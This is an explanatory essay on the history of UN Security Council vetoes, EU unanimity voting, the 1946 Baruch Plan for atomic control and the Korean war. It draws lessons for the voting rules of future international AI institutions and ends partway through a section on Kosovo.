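# United Nations Security Council vetoes and European Union unanimity rules: their record and what it predicts for AI institutions

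## How the two vetoes work and why states accepted them

The United Nations Security Council is responsible for keeping international peace, and its decisions bind all 193 UN member states. It has fifteen members. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has a seat, elects ten of them for two-year terms. The other five, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are permanent, and any one of them can veto a substantive decision by voting against it, even if enough other members support it for it to pass. The European Union, whose 27 member states make much of their law together, gives all of them a comparable veto, but only on certain subjects, mainly foreign policy and taxation. Decisions on these subjects require unanimity, which means they fail if any member votes against them.

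Both vetoes have been used for decades, and people who expect governments to agree some day on international rules for advanced AI have begun to study that record. *Research note on the UN Charter*, by van der Merwe and Hadshar for the research group Forethought, retraces the founding of the UN with such an agreement in mind. The founders of an AI body would need to choose a voting rule and decide who could block which decisions.

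### The Security Council rule

The Security Council veto comes from Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, the treaty that founded the organisation in 1945, although the Charter never uses the word "veto". The article requires any decision on a matter other than procedure to have nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A draft therefore passes only if at least nine of the fifteen members vote yes and none of the five permanent members votes no. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) records that the threshold was seven votes out of eleven until 1965.

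The Charter's word "concurring" seems to require all five permanent members to vote yes, and some early commentators read it that way. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, a history of the veto by the lawyer Robert James (2023), traces how Council members came to treat concurrence as the lack of a negative vote, so that neither abstention nor absence blocks a draft. In 1971 the International Court of Justice described that reading as generally accepted. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but can tolerate it can therefore abstain and let the others adopt it.

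Each hurdle stopped a draft resolution on 30 October 2026, when the Security Council voted on the UN mission in Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco annexed. An American draft won eleven votes but failed because Russia voted against it. A rival Russian draft then drew three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The United States cast the one vote against, which does not count as a veto because the draft was six votes short of the nine it needed.

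Procedural questions, such as what goes on the agenda and whether to call the General Assembly into emergency session, need nine votes from any members and cannot be vetoed. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) describes how Russia objected in September 2026 to the Council's taking up Iran's nuclear programme, arguing that the item had lapsed. The debate went ahead, and Russia's "no" became decisive only when the Council voted on the draft resolution.

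In 1945 the smaller states asked the great powers who would decide whether a question is procedural. The great powers answered that this preliminary question would itself be open to a veto. A permanent member could therefore, in principle, veto the claim that a matter is procedural and then veto the matter itself. James reports that no such vote has arisen since 1959. Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain in certain votes, but members have mostly ignored this duty since the early 1950s.

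### From the League of Nations to San Francisco

The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, had far more vetoes. Its Covenant, in force from 1920, required every member present to agree to decisions in both the Council and the Assembly, except on procedure and a few other matters. James counts up to 15 vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly. When Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and China asked for collective action, Japan vetoed the resolution condemning the invasion and then left the League. The United States had never joined, because too few senators would accept a treaty that seemed to commit the country to other people's wars. The UN's wartime planners therefore wanted fewer vetoes, but they also wanted the strongest states to be members. They could achieve both by giving a veto only to the great powers.

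The leaders of all four wartime powers (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) wanted a veto, and James finds little support for the common account that Stalin forced it on a reluctant Roosevelt. They disagreed over whether a power should keep its veto in a dispute to which it was a party. The Soviet Union, which expected to have no friends on the Council, refused any exception. Its allies wanted one, though less and less firmly. In January 1945 Roosevelt told an official that he worried about a quarrel between the United States and Mexico reaching a Council on which Washington could not vote. At Yalta in February, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed that the permanent members would have a veto on all substantive matters, except that a party to a dispute would abstain when the Council voted on peaceful settlement. A permanent member could still veto sanctions or the use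 of force in its own dispute.

This text was nearly finished when the other delegations arrived in San Francisco that April. Many objected that it contradicted the "sovereign equality" the great powers had proclaimed during the war. Herbert Evatt, the Australian delegate, made the most careful objection. He accepted a veto over the use of force, since the big powers would have to do the fighting, but opposed a veto on "a talking match". Among other things, he proposed requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion.

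He got part of what he wanted through a concession made in Moscow. On 1 June the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced that even discussing a dispute would require the consent of all the permanent members. The American envoy Harry Hopkins raised the point with Stalin five days later. Stalin dismissed it as insignificant, and the veto has not applied to discussion since.

The great powers stayed united on everything else. Senator Tom Connally of Texas, a member of the American delegation, told the doubters they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report, "We tore up the charter!" He then ripped his copy of the draft to pieces in front of them. The committee approved the veto on 20 June by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba against and 15 delegations, nearly a third of those present, abstaining.

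Connally was probably not bluffing. Truman later wrote that no arrangement without the veto would have passed the Senate, which approved the Charter in July by 89 votes to 2. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, whose note rests on only about 20 hours of research, think a veto was close to inevitable because Congress would have insisted on one for the United States and the Soviet Union would have needed one to match. They and James both think France's seat was a matter of chance. James calls the vetoes "evitable" in his title, but he is arguing about how many there were, who held them and what they covered. He still thinks there would have been no UN without vetoes for at least the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union.

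The sponsors' official reason for the veto was that they could not accept a duty to act on a matter as serious as war and peace because of a decision they had not agreed to. This made most sense for the organisation they were then planning, in which a committee of the permanent members' chiefs of staff would direct forces under UN command. Cold War disputes had made that committee ineffective by 1948, but the veto, which was partly meant to restrain those forces, remained.

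### Unanimity in the European Union

EU governments meet in two bodies with similar names. Ministers vote in the Council of the EU, usually called "the Council", while presidents and prime ministers meet in the European Council, which sets the EU's general direction. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing 65% of the EU's population. Thirteen states can block a proposal, as can a group of at least four with more than 35% of the population. The Council estimates that about 80% of EU legislation passes this way. The veto is therefore the exception in the EU, whereas in the Security Council it applies to all substantive decisions.

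For foreign policy the exception is Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union, which makes unanimity the rule and then lists cases for qualified majority. Ministers may use the majority to carry out a foreign-policy decision already in force, to act on the European Council's decisions about strategic interests, to adopt a proposal that the European Council has specifically asked the EU's foreign-policy chief to make, and to appoint a special representative. Apart from the appointments, all of these depend on some earlier decision that every government let pass. A government can also halt a majority vote by declaring "vital and stated reasons of national policy", after which the matter may go up to the leaders, who decide by unanimity. None of the exceptions extends to military or defence decisions. (The article contains a passerelle clause as well, through which the leaders could widen the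 list if all of them agreed.)

As in the Security Council, an abstention does not block a decision. Article 31 also allows a more formal kind, called constructive abstention. A state that formally declares its abstention need not apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the Union and must not obstruct the Union's action. Cyprus abstained in this way in 2008 over the EU's police and justice mission in Kosovo. If the states using constructive abstention make up at least a third of the membership and at least a third of the population, the decision fails.

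Taxation comes under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, where Article 113 requires unanimity to harmonise value-added tax, excise duties and other indirect taxes. Article 115 requires unanimity for directives that align national laws that directly affect the internal market. Company taxation falls under Article 115 because Article 114, which allows internal-market laws to pass by majority, excludes tax. The European Parliament shares the power to legislate on most subjects, but on these tax measures it gives only an opinion. Constructive abstention is not available, and a tax directive binds every state, so a finance minister who dislikes one must either apply it at home or block it for all 27.

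European governments adopted their unanimity rules piecemeal. The Treaty of Rome of 1957 provided for a gradual move to majority voting, which Charles de Gaulle resisted by keeping French ministers away from the Council for half of 1965. In the truce that followed, France maintained that when very important interests were at stake, talks must continue until everyone agreed. In the Single European Act of 1986, governments gave up the veto over most of the law needed for the single market but kept it for tax. When they brought foreign policy into the Union at Maastricht in 1992, they required unanimity. Governments seem to have accepted majority voting where each expected to win more often than it lost over many decisions, and to have kept the veto where a single defeat might be hard to explain to voters. Every EU member holds this veto equally, so Malta can block a tax directive just as Germany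 can, whereas only the five permanent members hold a veto in the Security Council.

### The Security Council's record

From 1946 to the end of 2025 the permanent members used the veto 320 times, on 264 draft resolutions and amendments. Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, gives these figures in *Living with the Veto* (2026), based on lists that Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws keep for their handbook of Council procedure. There are more vetoes than drafts because two or three members sometimes veto the same text. Two of the vetoes, on the choice of a Secretary-General in 1953 and 1996, took place in private meetings whose records don't identify the vetoing state. The other 318 divide as follows.

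| Permanent member | Vetoes to end of 2025 | Of these, on new UN members | Before 1990 | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 155 | 51 | 114 | 41 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 67 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 21 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

A third of the Soviet vetoes blocked applicants for UN membership, several of which applied repeatedly and were vetoed each time (Sievers and Daws 2025, *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*). If those vetoes are set aside, Moscow has cast 104 vetoes on questions of peace and security and Washington has cast 87.

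The Soviet Union and the United States relied on the veto in different periods. The vote-by-vote list in SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) shows that the Soviet Union had cast 101 of its 114 vetoes by the end of 1965, when it was regularly outnumbered at the UN. The United States cast none until March 1970, then 67 in twenty years, most often on behalf of Israel. By 1970 decolonisation had brought many new states into the UN, and they often voted against the United States. Britain and France last cast vetoes in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the US invasion of Panama.

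Security Council vetoes were frequent until 1989, became less common after that, and rose again from 2015. They stopped 193 proposals from 1946 to 1989 (4.4 a year), 30 from 1990 to 2014 (1.2 a year), and 37 from 2015 to 2024 (3.7 a year). They stopped four more in 2025.

Three drafts met a veto between January and the end of October 2026:

- On 7 April China and Russia vetoed a draft on the safety of shipping in and near the Strait of Hormuz. It is the only veto that United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), an online handbook chapter with updates to 30 August 2026, lists for the year to that date.
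- On 17 September the same two stopped an American draft to extend the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained.
- On 30 October Russia alone vetoed the American draft on Western Sahara.

These bring the total to 325 vetoes on 267 proposals. The earlier figure of 320 also appears in SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which runs to 7 April 2026. The match is a coincidence, because that table includes the April pair and omits the two unattributed vetoes.

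### The price of agreement and the risk of being outvoted

Every voting rule trades protection from harmful decisions against ease of reaching agreement. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, gives the classic account of this tradeoff. The more members a decision needs, the smaller each member's risk that the rest will impose something harmful on it, and unanimity removes that risk. But agreement also becomes harder to reach, and the difficulty rises fastest near unanimity because the last few holdouts can demand large concessions. The best rule minimizes the combined burden of harmful decisions and bargaining, so it varies with the subject. A state may sensibly accept being outvoted on product labelling but not on war.

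The calculation also depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens if there is no decision. Little may change, or a war may go on or a mandate expire. In the Western Sahara votes, the United States wanted to end the peacekeeping mission the following April and replace it with a political mission, while Russia wanted to extend it for a year. Neither got its way, and according to Lederer (2026), *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, the mandate was due to expire the next day. In the Iranian case, by contrast, the sanctions stayed in force and the veto removed only the experts who monitored them, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). A member that likes the default has a strong bargaining position under any veto rule because it only has to wait.

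A veto also has no hold on what a member does by itself. Call the power to act, or to put a proposal into effect, without the others' consent an initiative right. (In EU jargon the "right of initiative" is something else, the European Commission's right to propose laws.) A simple model shows how differently the two powers behave as the number of holders grows. Suppose that each of *n* holders independently assents to a proposal with probability *p*. If all must assent, the proposal passes with probability

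*pⁿ*.

If instead any one of them can carry it out alone, and *p* is the chance that a given holder wants to, it happens with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

Adding veto holders makes action less likely. If each holder has a 95% chance of approving a proposal (*p* = 0.95), one that needs everyone's approval passes 77% of the time with five holders, since 0.95⁵ is about 0.77, but only 25% of the time with 27. For 27 holders to do as well as the five, each would have to approve about 99 proposals in 100. Under the second formula, adding holders of an initiative right makes action more likely. If each holder has only a 5% chance of wanting to take some drastic step, the chance that at least one takes it is 23% with five holders and 75% with 27.

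Real governments do not decide independently, so the share of proposals that pass can differ greatly from a calculation that assumes they do. Veto holders with shared interests tend to refuse the same proposals. If they all refuse the same 5%, then 95% pass however many holders there are. If their refusals overlap as little as possible, five holders block 25% of proposals and 27 block all of them. The pass rate can therefore be anywhere from 75% to 95% with five holders, and from zero to 95% with 27. The 25% pass rate calculated for 27 independent holders illustrates how vetoes add up and is not a forecast for the EU.

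The Security Council's own list shows that the five permanent members' vetoes are far from independent. China cast sixteen vetoes between 2007 and 2025, all of them together with Russia. Britain and France cast none. Either Russia or the United States voted against every draft vetoed in those years, so for most purposes the Council had two active vetoes, with China sometimes joining Russia's.

Bargaining also upsets the model, because it changes *p*. Sponsors can raise the chance of agreement by rewriting a draft until the doubtful member accepts it, or by offering that member something elsewhere. Russia defends the veto on this ground, arguing that it pushes Council members to compromise. But a government that knows its consent is indispensable may also refuse what it would otherwise have accepted, hoping to get something in return, which lowers the chance of agreement. Which effect is larger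 has to be judged from the cases.

Much of the bargaining leaves no written record. Diplomats speak of a pocket veto when the threat of a "no" keeps a draft from a vote or weakens it. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where such threats prevented meaningful action. It acknowledges that the threats are very hard to document, because a draft enters the written record only if its sponsors circulate it as an official document, which they mostly do when they expect it to pass. The count of 264 drafts and amendments is therefore a minimum. Its rise since 2000 is also hard to interpret, because a sponsor who forces a vote it is sure to lose turns a pocket veto into a counted one. Sievers and Daws attribute the rise partly to members being less willing than before to hide the Council's divisions.

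## The Baruch Plan of 1946: atomic control and the demand for no veto

In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that no state should be able to veto punishments for breaking atomic rules. Less than a year earlier, the US Senate had approved the UN Charter, which gave the United States a veto. The General Assembly had created the commission in January 1946 to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful and rid national arsenals of atomic weapons. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada, and only the United States had atomic bombs.

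In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study these talks for lessons about technologies such as AI. In their view, influential people in a state with a technological monopoly rarely think seriously about giving it up.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The American position began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. The committee took advice from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The board's leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had worked on the wartime bomb. Their report, finished in March 1946, started from the view that inspection alone could not work. Most of the steps that produce fuel for a power station also produce material for a bomb, so an inspector who found a state running such a plant would have to guess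 its purpose.

The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else found running one would plainly be breaking the rules. States could still build power stations under licence, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants wrongly believed no one could turn into a weapon. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

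The report specified no punishments. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) describes a violation imagined by one member of the group. The ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to seize the Authority's plant. He needs about a year to make a bomb, during which the other member states go to war with him using conventional weapons. The consultants thus expected a serious breach to lead to war, but they considered who would authorise it a political question outside their remit.

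### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, and Congress trusted him. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch had put in writing that there would be no agreement without Congress's consent.

Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and he insisted on penalties. The Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed penalties as unworkable. Lilienthal granted that his plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. Generals and admirals disagreed among themselves, and Truman sided with Baruch.

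Baruch told the Commission on 14 June that there should be fixed penalties for offences ranging from possession of a bomb to running a dangerous plant without a licence. According to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he conceded that this "goes straight to the veto power", which would let a permanent member shield itself or a friend. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He argued that there would be little time to act, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

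The American delegation filled in the details that summer, proposing that the Security Council decide how to respond to serious violations, with no veto. The Americans maintained that this left the Charter's principle of unanimity intact, because the exception covered only atomic energy and states would accept it freely by joining the treaty. They also suggested that the treaty might widen the meaning of "armed attack" in Article 51 of the Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence, to include some preparations for an atomic attack.

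### The Soviet answer and the order of steps

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order of Baruch's plan. States would first sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to ensure compliance. The veto would remain. Wu quotes the historian Joseph Nogee, who judged this "no plan at all" because it left the form of international control deliberately vague.

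The two governments disagreed about what should happen first, and each had good reason to fear the other's proposed sequence. Under Baruch's plan, surveying the world's uranium and thorium would be one of the Authority's earliest tasks. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole control system was working. To Moscow, this meant showing foreigners where its mines and plants were, which could help an enemy bomb them, while the Americans kept their weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe call the arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would give up little in the early stages and so could walk away partway through, losing almost nothing. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same objection that year. He wrote that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and that the United States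 was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue.

Washington, by contrast, feared that if it destroyed its bombs first, it would have no way of knowing whether anyone was secretly building new ones, and would have lost the weapon it was counting on to deter a larger Soviet army in Europe.

The order of steps was also a question about voting, because the majority on the Commission wanted the Commission to decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. The Soviet Union could usually rely only on Poland to vote with it there, so it could not have delayed the timetable. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be "in reality, probably… American".

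After two years of talks, delegates still disagreed about whether a ban on atomic weapons or a system of control should come first. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948), the Ukrainian delegate compared the Americans to Chicago butchers who, faced with a ban on slaughtering cattle, demand that the city first take control of the ore from which knives are made. The Colombian delegate could not see how anyone would check that a ban was working before a control body existed. Both objections had merit, since a ban could not be verified without controls, but putting controls in place first would leave the United States armed during the transition.

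### The vote of 30 December 1946 and the veto of 1948

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. On 30 December the Commission adopted its first report, which included his clause against the veto, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States voted in favour. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* for the New York Herald Tribune, and a cable home that evening from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), both report the ten-to-none vote.

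The plan did not fail on 30 December, and nobody had a veto in the Atomic Energy Commission, which adopted its second report in September 1947 by ten votes even though the Soviet Union voted against it. Some later accounts get this wrong. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write in their timeline that the plan failed that day because of a Soviet veto. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council and say that people understood the two abstentions as an effective veto. The abstentions were still a warning, because Gromyko had just told the meeting that the clause contradicted the Charter, and the December report went next to the Security Council, where he could block it.

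The Council debated the first report until March 1947 without reaching agreement, then sent the question back to the Commission. It never took up the second report, because it was busy with Palestine and the dispute between India and Pakistan. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission declared an impasse and asked to suspend its work.

The Soviet Union did not veto the plan until 22 June 1948, when the United States asked the Council to approve the majority's version as the basis for international control. Nine members voted for the draft, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine, then a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, voted against. Canada immediately proposed that the Council send the three reports to the General Assembly. Gromyko insisted that this too was a matter of substance. Under the great powers' 1945 agreement, he could have used his veto on that preliminary question, but he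 chose not to. The Canadian text passed by nine votes to none, with the two Soviet delegations abstaining. That November the Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6 in a non-binding resolution.

The 1948 veto denied the plan the Council's approval but had little other effect, because the Authority could be created only by treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Baruch proposed abolishing the veto over punishments, but no voting rule could have made the Soviet Union sign the treaty.

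### Did the veto clause sink the plan?

People who blame the clause can point to how much of the argument was about it. Gromyko attacked it in his first reply and was still attacking it in December, when Kihss called it the only major point of divergence. Bechhoefer, a historian of the postwar arms talks on whom Wu relies, thinks the Soviet Union took the clause as a sign that the United States meant to attack agreement among the great powers, the basis of the postwar settlement. He also thinks the clause let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", by defending the Charter when it might otherwise have had to explain its objections to the controls.

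On 30 December 1946 Gromyko accepted that the inspection and control bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases". The two sides might then have explored a compromise in which inspectors worked free of any veto while punishments remained subject to one. Wu, following Bechhoefer, thinks Baruch may have missed a chance here. (Both date the offer to 1947, after Baruch had resigned, but Kihss reports nearly the same words from the December meeting.) Baruch had told the American public that the no-veto clause was vital, which made it hard for him to back down.

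Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought at the time that Baruch's demand for no veto had little value. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse and the other states would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. Zaidi and Dafoe agree and call the veto "strategically irrelevant". This argument is convincing for a violation by the Soviet Union or the United States, but less so for one by a small state with a powerful protector, because a Council without the veto could have ordered sanctions that all UN members had to apply. Baruch's side worried about Soviet allies as well as the Soviet Union, so the clause had somewhat more value than its critics claimed.

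Removing the dispute over the veto would still have left the larger disagreements in place. The Australian cable lists three Soviet objections on the day of the vote. One was about the veto, and the others were that the control system was not squarely under the Security Council and that a ban on the weapons had to come first. In July Gromyko had rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". After Baruch left, the Soviet Union offered twelve amendments to the first report, several on matters other than the veto, such as whether there should be one treaty or more. The Commission accepted none.

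After Hiroshima, Stalin committed himself to building a Soviet bomb and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Memories that old can be unreliable, but this one fits the papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The archive's introduction describes Stalin and Molotov following the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

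The United States was hardly more willing. In Zaidi and Dafoe's reading, the administration had given up any hope of agreement by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. Many officials wanted to keep the bomb as a deterrent because the army had shrunk quickly after the war. They also expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart in 1948, a year before the first Soviet test.

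Inspection may have been the hardest obstacle. Any scheme open enough to assure Washington that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb would also have exposed the country to spying and perhaps to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that both governments could have accepted. They conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it, and that only very different circumstances could have prevented it, such as Stalin dying in late 1945 or a rough balance of both atomic and conventional forces.

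The evidence favours this second reading, although nobody put the plan to Moscow without the veto clause, and Zaidi and Dafoe admit that they had far less historical work on the Soviet side to draw on. The clause probably made a bad negotiation worse. But neither government would surrender its initiative right, the power to build bombs without anyone's consent, and no Security Council voting rule affected that power. Having no agreement suited both well enough. During the talks, the American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

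### Lessons drawn for other technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe take some encouragement from the episode. A frightening technology, arriving just after a terrible war, turned international control, an idea that would normally have looked naive, into official American policy within a year. But much of the support was shallow. Baruch and his team backed international control only as long as the United States did not have to compromise substantially.

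More recent writers on AI have mostly concluded that the plan asked for too much. *Cold War to Code War*, from the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure to states' resistance to giving up sovereignty, and is more hopeful about the later US–Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single body with a monopoly on the technology. Its example is the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. This comparison makes partial measures look somewhat better than they should, because by 1957 both superpowers had large nuclear programmes and the agency did not require either to give up its bombs.

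## Korea, Kosovo and Iraq: force used without the agreement of all five

Defenders of the Security Council veto argue above all that it keeps the UN from going to war against a great power. Helal (2015), in *Am I My Brother’s Keeper?*, quotes a British delegate who told the San Francisco conference that if the UN turned on a great power, the result would be "that very war which it is designed to prevent". The claim is hard to test, because a great power whose interests are at stake can almost always use its veto. In June 1950, however, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, so it cast no veto when the Council authorised a war in Korea that grew within months into a war with China.

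### Korea and the missing Soviet veto

The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, walked out of the Security Council in January 1950 because China's seat still belonged to the Nationalist government, which had lost the mainland to the Communists and retreated to Taiwan. He announced that Moscow would ignore any decision the Council took while the Nationalists sat there, according to History.com's *Soviets boycott United Nations Security Council*. He was still away on 25 June, when North Korea invaded South Korea.

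The Council passed three resolutions within twelve days of North Korea's invasion of South Korea. Resolution 82, passed on the day of the invasion, found a breach of the peace and called on the North to withdraw. Resolution 83, two days later, recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack and "restore international peace and security in the area". Resolution 84, on 7 July, set up a unified command under the United States. The United Nations University's *Origin of Uniting for Peace* (2024) describes how the three resolutions together came to count as authority for the American-led war.

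Resolution 83 needed the votes of seven of the eleven members, and the voting record in the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 83 (1950)* shows exactly seven in favour. Yugoslavia voted against, Egypt and India did not vote, and the Soviet Union was absent. One of the seven votes came from Nationalist China. If the Communists had held that seat, as Moscow wanted, the resolution would almost certainly have failed even without a Soviet veto.

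Malik came back on 1 August, when it was his turn to preside, and immediately ruled that the Nationalist delegate could not take part. The Council overruled him by eight votes to three. *Uniting for Peace Resolution of the United Nations*, a legal commentary from the time, attributes a 31-day delay in further action on Korea to his manoeuvres in the chair. On 6 September he vetoed an American draft that condemned North Korea and asked all states not to help it. But he could not undo the Council's resolutions of June and July, because they had no end date and the United States could have vetoed any attempt to repeal them.

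That autumn the UN forces drove the North Koreans back and followed them across the 38th parallel into North Korea. On 7 October the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, encouraged this by recommending steps towards stability throughout Korea and a single elected government. In early November the UN command reported contact with Chinese troops. According to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council to the General Assembly* (1951), a delegate from Beijing told the Council on 28 November that only a river separated his country from the fighting, and that Chinese "volunteers" were going to Korea's aid. Two days later Malik vetoed a draft resolution by six states. According to the French delegate, it would have told Beijing that its action broke the Charter and that it had nothing to fear for its frontier. The war with China lasted until the armistice of July 1953.

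### How much the Korean case can prove

Defenders of the veto can point to Korea, where the Council backed a war in the Soviet Union's absence and the forces it backed ended up fighting China. This was the only time a great power's veto was missing, so it is the closest the Council's history comes to an experiment. It shows that a Council majority will authorise force that a great power strongly opposes. It is much weaker evidence that a Soviet veto would have prevented the war with China.

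The United States would probably have fought in Korea without the Council. The Soviet delegate complained in November that President Truman had ordered American forces in at noon on 27 June, several hours before the Council met to adopt Resolution 83. UN backing gave the Americans legitimacy, a flag and some allied troops, but they might have fought a similar war without it. The Soviet Union had returned to the Council two months before the advance into the North, which brought China into the war. By then it could veto new resolutions, but doing so would not have stopped the armies.

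China's reasons for fighting had little to do with how the Council voted. Its delegate complained that American aircraft had violated Chinese airspace ninety times since late August and that the US Seventh Fleet was keeping the Communists from taking Taiwan. Stalin also pressed Mao to intervene. *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War*, in The Moscow Times, describes a Russian copy of a message from Mao, which suggests that he hesitated at first.

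The boycott was deliberate, which further undermines the comparison. In *Letter from Filipov*, a message sent under a pseudonym to the Czechoslovak leader Klement Gottwald that August, Stalin (1950) gave four reasons for staying away: to show solidarity with Communist China, to expose American policy towards it as foolish, to deprive the Council's decisions of legitimacy and to give Washington "a free hand" to commit more follies. He added that a United States worn out by fighting China would be unable to start a third world war for some time.

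Two historians disagree about this letter in the Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* Donggil Kim takes it at face value and concludes that Stalin wanted the Americans to get stuck in Korea. He points out that North Korea was still winning when Stalin wrote, so Stalin had little need for excuses. William Stueck thinks Stalin was reassuring a nervous ally after the fact. In April, Stalin had told the North Korean leader that American intervention was unlikely, and in June he had rejected his aides' advice to return to the Council.

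Stueck's account fits Stalin's behaviour before the war better, but both accounts make it hard to treat the boycott as a test of the veto. If Kim is right, Stalin withheld his veto because he wanted the war that followed. Stueck suggests that Stalin may have considered a veto more dangerous than staying away, because he feared that returning to block the Council would bring him closer to a direct clash with the United States.

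### Uniting for Peace

Once Malik was back, American officials expected nothing more from the Council on Korea and turned to the General Assembly. On 3 November 1950 the Assembly adopted their proposal, *Uniting for peace* (UN General Assembly, 1950), by 52 votes to 5. The resolution requires the Assembly to take up a matter at once when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures to UN members, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If the Assembly is not sitting, any seven members of the Council (now nine) or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours.

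Under the Charter, an Assembly recommendation on peace and security needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting. Unlike a Council decision, it is not binding. The Assembly also asked governments to keep units of their armed forces ready for UN service, but it could not require them to. Uniting for Peace therefore lets a large majority approve action that a permanent member has blocked in the Council, but the action still depends on states willing to carry it out.

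The UN Charter bars the General Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is handling, so on 31 January 1951 the Council removed Korea from its agenda. The Soviet Union voted for the removal, arguing that the item had been illegal from the start. The next day the Assembly found that China had engaged in aggression. The Assembly's more recent emergency sessions have dealt with Ukraine and Gaza.

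### Kosovo and Iraq

In 1999 and 2003, governments that expected to be refused authorisation went to war without it. Yugoslav forces in early 1999 were fighting ethnic Albanian rebels in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia, and driving civilians from their homes. NATO decided to intervene but did not seek the Council's authorisation because, as Security Council Report explains, its members feared a veto from Russia and possibly from China. It began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March and continued for 78 days. Two days into the campaign, Russia asked the Council to demand a halt and lost by twelve votes to three. Even with nine votes in favour, the draft would have faced vetoes from the three permanent members that belong to NATO. (French officials began that same year to work on ideas for restraining the veto in humanitarian crises, which later grew into a pledge.)

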